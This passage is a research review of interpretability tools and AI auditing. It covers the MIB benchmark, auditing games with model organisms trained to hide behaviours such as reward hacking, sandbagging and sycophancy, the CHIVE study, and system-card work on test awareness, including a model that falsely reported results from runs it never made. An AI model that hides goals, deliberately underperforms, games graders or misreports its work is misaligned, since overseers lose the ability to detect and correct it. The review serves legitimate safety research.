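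This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues say that the correlation changes sign on other tasks. The relationship also depended on the application. When they stored most of the model's weights at lower precision and protected the components that each method ranked highest, faithfulness under zero ablation significantly predicted the remaining accuracy (0.73), but faithfulness under patching did not. Fine-tuning only the weights in a circuit improved the model no more than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size.

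## Usefulness in audits for hidden behaviours

An auditor looks for unwanted behaviours that nobody has yet noticed in a model, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Mueller and colleagues want MIB's leaderboards to advise people who use interpretability tools, so an auditor might simply pick the method at the top. That choice makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Methods with better scores are better at locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour.
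2. Better localization gives the auditor a better explanation of the behaviour.
3. Auditors with better explanations find more problems.

Mueller and colleagues expect their benchmark, MIB, mainly to show which localization methods are best in general, "regardless of downstream application". No published study appears to have tested whether methods that rank higher on MIB do better in audits. There also appears to be no published study that used a circuit method in a blind audit, where the auditor doesn't know what the model is hiding.

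### What an auditor lacks

A better score doesn't always mean better localization, since CPR rewards overshoot and a flexible featurizer can raise IIA by computing the variable itself. Even a correctly located circuit still has to be interpreted. *ADAG* (2026) automates interpretation for circuits made of smaller features. It groups features that respond to similar parts of the prompt and affect the output in similar ways. One language model then proposes a description of each group, and another scores the descriptions. MIB doesn't test interpretation, so a method could rise in the ranking without making its circuits any easier to explain.

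The bigger obstacle is that an auditor must already know what a behaviour is to localize it. MIB supplies a known behaviour, matched pairs of original and counterfactual prompts, and the correct answers. Suppose a model has a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. To trace it with EAP-IG, an auditor would already need to know about the preference in order to write a prompt that triggers it, a similar prompt that doesn't, and two candidate answers to compare.

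Circuit methods can still help once someone has found a problem. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports a circuit in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct for a planted backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Removing the circuit, 0.42% of the model, eliminated the backdoor and left general abilities intact. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI look for the SAE features responsible for misaligned answers. In both cases the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. MIB's set-up is much closer to this kind of diagnosis or repair than to a blind audit.

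An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour in advance could also trace the circuits behind ordinary answers and look for anything out of place, such as a feature about Russia in an answer about farm subsidies. A benchmark for this approach would have to reward noticing an unexpected part among many expected ones, and neither of MIB's tracks does that.

### Auditing games

An auditing game directly measures success at finding problems. Researchers train a model to have a behaviour and hide it, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

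Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The game included SAEs and several other techniques, so it is unclear how much SAEs contributed. Anthropic researchers separately studied a model that exploits the same kind of flaw and found an internal feature connected with the hidden goal. They did not run a game, and said they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of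 five once they could also train the models.

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and greatly increased the number of models.

### How AuditBench compares auditing tools

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of implanting them, and two kinds of training against confession. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many answers, while others, such as inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, appear only in certain situations. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from documents that describe it. The training against confession was either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which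 teaches a model to imitate examples, or KTO, which uses both examples to imitate and examples to avoid. The KTO models confessed less often than the SFT models.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

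Seven of the tools are black-box, meaning that they use only the target's inputs and outputs:

- Prefilling writes the first words of the target's answer, and the target has to continue from there.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion gives the target a piece of plain text to continue, outside any conversation.
- Scaffolded versions of these three tools use a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs and return all the results at once.
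- Petri is an automated auditing program, and the agent can read its 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations with the target.

The other five are white-box tools, which read or change the target's activations. Two steer the target by adding a direction to its activations, one towards honesty and one towards the kind of answer that prefilling produces. An SAE tool lists active features. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in plain English. None of the 12 tools finds circuits or tests a named causal variable. The SAE is the clearest overlap with MIB, where it did no better than raw dimensions.

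| Agent's access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three unscaffolded tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The success of the three best tools depends heavily on how the targets learned their behaviour. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own hidden behaviour may produce similar text when given a passage to continue. In that case, the tool would be recovering training data and would be much less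 useful against a behaviour that no document had described.

The results for white-box tools also vary by type of model. The table gives the average for all five, compared with chat alone.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | SFT | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
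| Conversations | KTO | down 3.8 points |

Across all four types of model, the white-box tools as a group made almost no difference. Honesty steering pulled their average down by doing 13 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 3 points better than chat. Activation oracles and the other form of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

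Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the 28 SFT models and none of the KTO models, and their overall results include those 12. Some of the white-box tools' advantage on SFT models could therefore come from tuning. But tuning can't explain the whole advantage, because the development models included equal numbers trained on conversations and on documents, and the tools hardly helped on those trained on conversations.

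AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every target has a hidden behaviour, and it doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without investigating and succeed on 71% of the models, a higher rate than the study's agent achieved with any of the tools. That agent didn't have the list, but the list is now public and may be in newer models' training data.

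### When SAE features helped

SAEs clearly helped in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. On the version trained with documents and SFT, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until it noticed that the model was biased against AI regulation in particular.

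The argument from localization to audits predicts this kind of help. The agent used the features to decide where to look, then found the behaviour by asking ordinary questions. But an interpretability tool wasn't necessary, since scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Activation oracles, which are white-box like SAEs, succeeded in 14. The model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop the tools. They chose the case as an illustration, and since SAEs hardly changed the average on any type of model, gains this large must be rare or offset by losses elsewhere.

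Black-box tools had similar successes. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the SFT version trained on conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

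### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Some tools produced good evidence about a hidden behaviour but did not make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One problem is that agents use tools too little or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with this tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version of text completion reliably revealed. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

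A noisy tool can also draw the agent away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself. With the summaries, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering also distracted the agent, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

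The third cause is that recognising evidence is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE tool listed a closely related feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, the Petri summaries described the hidden behaviour itself, a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy.

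These explanations come mainly from reading what the agents did. The closest thing to an experiment is the comparison between ordinary and scaffolded tools, where the same technique went from no benefit to a gain of 16 to 23 points. But one call to a scaffolded tool can return a hundred results, so the gain may not come only from the agent using the tool better.

A more capable agent might close some of the gap by calling tools more often and forming better hypotheses. That would not necessarily favour white-box tools, since it would also ask better questions in chat. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, notes that researchers have found no clear gains for interpretability agents from current mechanistic tools such as activation oracles.

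### Cheap tests of a tool's output

Full agent runs are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two cheaper tests while developing their tools. In the single-turn test, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses without questioning the target. In the strong-evidence test, a language model that already knows the hidden behaviour judges separately whether each piece of output reveals the behaviour or at least points to the right area. A tool passes on a given model if at least 10% of its output meets this standard.

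The strong-evidence test resembles MIB in that the judge starts with the right answer. If a tool returns 50 results and 5 of them point to the hidden behaviour, the tool passes. But an agent has to pick out those 5 without knowing what they should look like, and the other 45 may suggest plausible alternatives.

Honesty steering shows how a tool can be tuned on such a test and still fail in use. Sheshadri and colleagues tried nine steering strengths and chose the one that best balanced strong evidence with coherent answers. At that strength, the agent did worse with honesty steering than with any other tool. However, the tests of SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens used a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received results from 50 prompts. This difference, rather than the agent's mistakes, could explain some of the tool-to-agent gap.

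MIB's tasks resemble an audit even less than these tests do. The tests at least use a tool's output on a model with a hidden behaviour, but good results on them did not reliably lead to success by the agent. A score for locating the mechanism that produces the answer "Mary" or a multiple-choice answer is unlikely to predict audit success better.

### White-box access and tool design

AuditBench does not show that black-box tools are better in principle. Its scaffolded tools accept a hint from the agent and can run new inputs for each hypothesis. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools accept no instructions and always return results for the same 50 prompts. An agent that suspected a bias about AI regulation could use a scaffolded tool to gather more evidence on that topic, but could not do so with the SAE tool.

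A later version of honesty steering shows how much design can matter. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated their direction from one pair of honest and dishonest answers and added it to the activations at every token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used 50 scenarios in which a model either admits or conceals a mistake. They tested many layers to choose one, and adjusted the activations only at tokens that a classifier classified as dishonest.

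An investigator using this tool found the hidden behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases on AuditBench's document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion, the best black-box tool, scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the same two groups of models, so the redesigned white-box tool did about as well. Herbster and colleagues didn't report results for the models trained on conversations, which would be a harder test.

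They report about 40% for the original tool on these models, while the figures in AuditBench imply about 29% for the SFT half. The two papers may use different versions of the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their KTO models sometimes wrote the user's next message after their own answer, traced this to faulty training data, and repeated all their experiments with corrected models.

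### Traces left by narrow training

Both kinds of tool may look better on model organisms than they would on ordinary models, because the training that plants a behaviour also leaves traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study of 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, to express a love of cats or to keep a word secret.

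Their method compares a model before and after fine-tuning.

1. Both versions read the same 10,000 pieces of text, which have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.
2. The researchers subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. They translate the average difference into related words. They also add an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests.

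One model had learned false facts about baking. The difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking methods.

An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to guess what each model had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it could ask five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. The best agent without the activation differences reached 39%, even with 50 questions.

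Minder and colleagues think that these traces are a form of overfitting. All the training documents for a model share a topic, so the model can predict them better by keeping that topic active constantly. In support of this, removing the trace made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few traces or none.

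The experiment is strong evidence that activations can reveal what a model has learned, but the 91% is a poor estimate of how often an auditor would succeed with a model trained in the ordinary way. The method also needs the original model for comparison, which a developer auditing its own fine-tuning would have but an outside auditor might not.

### The same behaviour trained in seven ways

AuditBench varies the training method, but its models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviours. A model that shows its bias in most answers should be easier to audit than one that rarely does, however it was trained. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) separates the two factors by matching models on the strength of their behaviour.

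The researchers planted three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. The 61 main models are based on two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The researchers used seven training methods for each behaviour. Six of them trained the model further after its normal training, using conversations, documents, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, added the behaviour to the preference data used in the model's normal training.

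Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the models for each behaviour showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it. On test prompts, nearly all were within six percentage points of the model from the seventh method. The researchers also checked that a language model reading ordinary answers to unrelated prompts could rarely guess the behaviour. One group of submarine models failed this check, so the researchers left it out of the main results. They then tried activation oracles, steering and two versions of the logit lens on each model.

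The training method still had a large effect on how easily the tools detected a behaviour. The more realistic seventh method gave the lowest or second-lowest scores in almost every comparison that used activation oracles or steering. The methods otherwise followed no consistent order. A method that made one behaviour easy to detect could make another hard to detect, and changing the base model sometimes changed the order.

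The researchers also trained 96 models to imitate the answers of models that already had the behaviours. The new models showed the behaviours about as often as the ones they imitated, but activation oracles correctly identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the main models. The oracles' average accuracy on the new models ranged from about 6% to 29%, depending on how the imitated model had learned its behaviour.

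Chance during training does not seem to explain the variation. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the baking models with the data in two other orders, the scores hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tools already did poorly on most of the baking models, so the scores had little room to change.

Mixing in unrelated data had less consistent effects than Minder and colleagues found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. So adding unrelated data does not reliably make a model organism a harder test. SAEs produced so little usable signal on these models that the researchers left them out of the main results.

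These are very small models with harmless behaviours, and the effects could be larger or smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model that hides something serious. But AuditBench's results show a similar pattern. The measured effect of white-box tools on an auditor's success rate would have been an increase of 6.7 points if the benchmark had contained only models trained on documents and SFT, and a decrease of between 3 and 4 points if it had contained only KTO models.

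Audit benchmarks can therefore mislead much as MIB can. A tool may score well because it suits the way the researchers built their test models, just as a circuit method may score well because it suits a formula. Audit benchmarks do measure what an auditor wants to know, which is whether someone finds the problem, but the results apply only to the models tested. Szablewski and colleagues advise benchmark developers to build each behaviour into models in many ways, match how strongly the models show it, and give little weight to the result for any single model. This would make comparisons between tools fairer, but it is still unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026).

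## Usefulness for explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can check an auditor's answer, because they know what they trained the model to do. When an ordinary model does something strange, nobody knows the true cause, but people can still check whether an explanation helps them predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed this standard, counterfactual simulatability.

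### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation was poor, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

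Chen and colleagues score explanations on precision (how often the reader's predictions match the model's answers) and generality (the diversity of the questions the explanation helps with). Explanations from the two language models they tested had about 80% precision on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%.

Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, since the reader might have predicted the answer anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares two predictions:

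without the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x′*)

with the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*)

Here *P* is the predictor, *x* the original input, *y* the model's answer to it, *x′* the changed input and *e* the explanation. Any improvement in the second prediction is due to *e*.

An explanation can pass this test without describing how the model works inside. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) separates simulatability from faithfulness, which it defines as agreement with the model's decision process. Two different mechanisms could respond identically to every change anyone tries, so a reader who had the wrong one in mind would still predict correctly.

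### An error that depends on two names

*Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, applies this standard to behaviours that nobody planted. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. For randomNum(10, 2), this means adding 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared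 in 1 of 30.

Further edits narrowed down the cause.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| They become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| They become "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| The rest of the script is removed | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |

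The best explanation is that a pair of names suggesting the two ends of a range leads Gemma to ignore the arithmetic. This explains both the high error rate with "upper" and "lower" and the low rate when only one of the original names remains. The rest of the script evidently has no effect. The explanation concerns only the prompt and the response, and doesn't identify any attention head or neuron.

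### How CHIVE tests interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues had every model they studied answer each of the same 4,714 prompts 30 times. About 90% of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers, picked out unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time, and wrote a yes-or-no question for recognising each one. It then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour. Each experiment edited the prompt and collected 30 new answers, and another model used the same yes-or-no question to count how many showed the behaviour.

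Each test question, drawn from these experiments, is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded everything in between. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the measured change is at most about 13 points, so the gap between the thresholds means that few labels are likely to be wrong by chance. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits that Opus thought worth trying.

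Three filters then removed claims with a vague cause, claims that failed to replicate, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma and 1,497 of 4,041 for the second target model, Qwen3-8B.

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition it has nothing else to go on. In the other conditions it can also call one of three tools up to five times:

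- An activation oracle answers the predictor's questions about the activations in a chosen part of the conversation.
- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of the activation at each of up to 32 chosen tokens.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 chosen tokens, with a label for each feature.

None of the tools helped. The table gives AUROC for the claims about Gemma. AUROC here is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two predictors from other companies, partly because Opus had also generated the claims.

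| Predictor's access | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. On the claims about Qwen3-8B, the tools again brought no improvement.

The result held under many variations. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and tokens. At every setting, giving Opus a tool changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval for the change included zero. The tools also didn't help on the full set of 4,433 claims or on a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons in writing before it answers. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool without finding any that worked. Karvonen led the work on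 activation oracles, and the other three authors helped develop NLAs, so they had no obvious motive to make these tools look bad.

It is unclear how much room for improvement there was. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, in which case even a perfect tool would score below 1. But it is probably possible to beat the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, and both slightly outperformed Opus on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033.

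### Why the tools did not help

The tools did change the predictor's yes-or-no answers, on 8% to 16% of claims depending on the tool, usually to "no effect". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for an overall drop of about two points.

Each claim is that something in the prompt causes a behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. When Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA on 479 true claims, its descriptions explicitly stated the cause for three (0.6%). The figure was still only 1.2% when they read the descriptions for every token in the conversation, so poor choice of tokens wasn't the reason.

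Weaker hints were more common. The NLA gave some support for the proposed cause in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these hints to the predictor's own estimate raised AUROC by only 0.001, so they gave Opus almost no information beyond what it could learn from the conversation.

Some hints were misleading. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described the activations there in terms of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

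In another case the NLA was useful. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't. The predictor lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

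Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why similar tools have done better on model organisms. Narrow training can make a planted concept active where nothing in the prompt explains it, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. In the xqc case, the cause was in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

### What the result means for circuit methods

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, so their study does not test the circuit methods that MIB ranks. They excluded steering and activation patching because the labels come from changing the prompt and observing the result. Patching in activations from a prompt with "a" and "b" would come close to running that experiment instead of predicting its outcome.

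They offer three possible reasons for the tools' failure. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, so a tool would need access to the model's weights or circuits. The information may be there, but current tools fail to extract it. Or the predictor may need more help to use the tools well. The first possibility would favour circuit methods, because a circuit is a proposal about which parts of a model affect which others. But the experiments don't distinguish between the three, so circuits might help, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

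A circuit method would also be hard to apply to the randomNum error before a researcher suspected the cause. For EAP-IG, the two candidate answers could be 9 and 11, at the point where Gemma states the upper limit, and the counterfactual prompt could be the script with renamed parameters. But a researcher would choose that prompt only after suspecting that the parameter names caused the error. The circuit could then help explain how they cause it.

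Information flow routes traces the model's output back through a single run. It doesn't need a counterfactual prompt, so it would fit the study's rules, but it was among the worst methods on CMD in MIB's first results. That low rank may matter less to someone who has no counterfactual, though a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour is doubtful evidence of what causes that behaviour.

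Sparse autoencoders are the only kind of tool tested in both MIB and CHIVE, and they did poorly in both. MIB selects features by their effect on the answer and ignores their labels, while CHIVE's predictor is given only the list of active features and their labels. Better labels could therefore improve the CHIVE result but not the MIB result.

### Interpretability in developers' system cards

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions by editing the prompt, so answering them well would not by itself make a tool useful. Karvonen and colleagues intend CHIVE as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle. These questions come up in system cards, the reports that developers publish on the safety and abilities of new models. In its cards, Anthropic often asks whether a model privately recognises that someone is testing it, because that recognition might make it behave better.

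Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, includes experiments that suppress the model's internal representations of being tested. A news article in Transformer, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, describes the results. Certain features became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

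The methods had become much more extensive by June 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 appeared. For most of the later stages of training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript to detect signs of dishonesty, cheating or awareness of being tested. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA to examine transcripts that looked concerning. Anthropic says it does not treat the NLA's descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts, because they can be made up. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates a concept with its situation, not that it acts on that concept.

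Anthropic therefore looked for other evidence. For example, the NLA suggested that during some coding exercises the model was aware that a grader would score its work. Anthropic built probes by comparing activations on sentences with and without a mention of grading, and these gave higher readings on the same transcripts. When researchers suppressed the grading directions, the model earned less reward and dropped some habits of presentation, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. The suppression experiment is the strongest evidence, because researchers changed the representation and observed the effect. Anthropic also tried to measure awareness of graders with sparse autoencoders, but failed.

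The evidence on the model's awareness of being tested was less consistent. Anthropic measured it with probes, with the NLA, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods distinguished tests from real use and gave higher readings on more suspicious scenarios, but their readings were only weakly correlated across transcripts. Either they measure different kinds of awareness, or some of them are too noisy or biased to trust.

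Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested also gave mixed results. Anthropic tried three directions on 200 scenarios, and only one clearly made the model both mention testing less and misbehave more. Directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, changed misbehaviour by a comparable or smaller amount, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

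Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a case in which an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had run nothing. The NLA's descriptions of the activations at that point mentioned inventing the experiment. A careful reader could have caught the false report without the NLA, because the model had no means of running code in that conversation. The NLA added the suggestion that the model knew the report was false, but nobody can check that independently. Anthropic found ten such patterns in the transcripts it examined and concluded that none pointed to significant misalignment.

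Anthropic turned these readings into a score for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

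cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. CHIVE gives a further reason for caution. A rating of 6 or more is a causal judgement based on internal readings, and the predictors in CHIVE got no better at causal judgements when they had such readings. The two tasks differ, since CHIVE asks about causes in the prompt and Anthropic about the model's own state, but nobody has shown that the second is easier.

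### Generating hypotheses and testing them

Defenders of these tools often say they are for generating hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced NLAs in 2026, take this view. If they are right, CHIVE tests the wrong skill, because it supplies the hypothesis and the task is to judge whether it is true.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that hypotheses are easy to generate. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to find the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older models, whose training data predates the NLA paper, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. They did this ten times per model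 and case. The table shows how often the guesses included the cause found with the NLA.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in the wrong language | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
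| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

This is good evidence that the NLA wasn't needed to think of these four explanations, but weaker evidence about hypotheses in general. Four published cases are a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so their wording may have contained hints. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could roughly explain almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, but they haven't tested this.

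They also accept that tools can be valuable for generating hypotheses when the behaviour is unknown, such as when someone is scanning many transcripts or looking for a planted behaviour. For example, SAE features led an AuditBench agent to ask about AI policy. The disagreement is therefore mainly about explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed.

A long list of guesses about such a behaviour is manageable if researchers can test each one by editing the prompt. The investigation stage of CHIVE cost about $0.96 for roughly 10 to 15 experiments, so testing 100 guesses would cost around $6 to $10, plus the cost of running the model under study. It is harder to tell whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, since an edit that makes the scenario more realistic usually changes other things too. The closest substitute is to change the suspected representation inside the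 model, as Anthropic did. MIB's causal variable track scores similar interventions, but only for variables whose correct value researchers can calculate for every prompt, which they can do for the carried digit but not for a model's belief that it is being tested.
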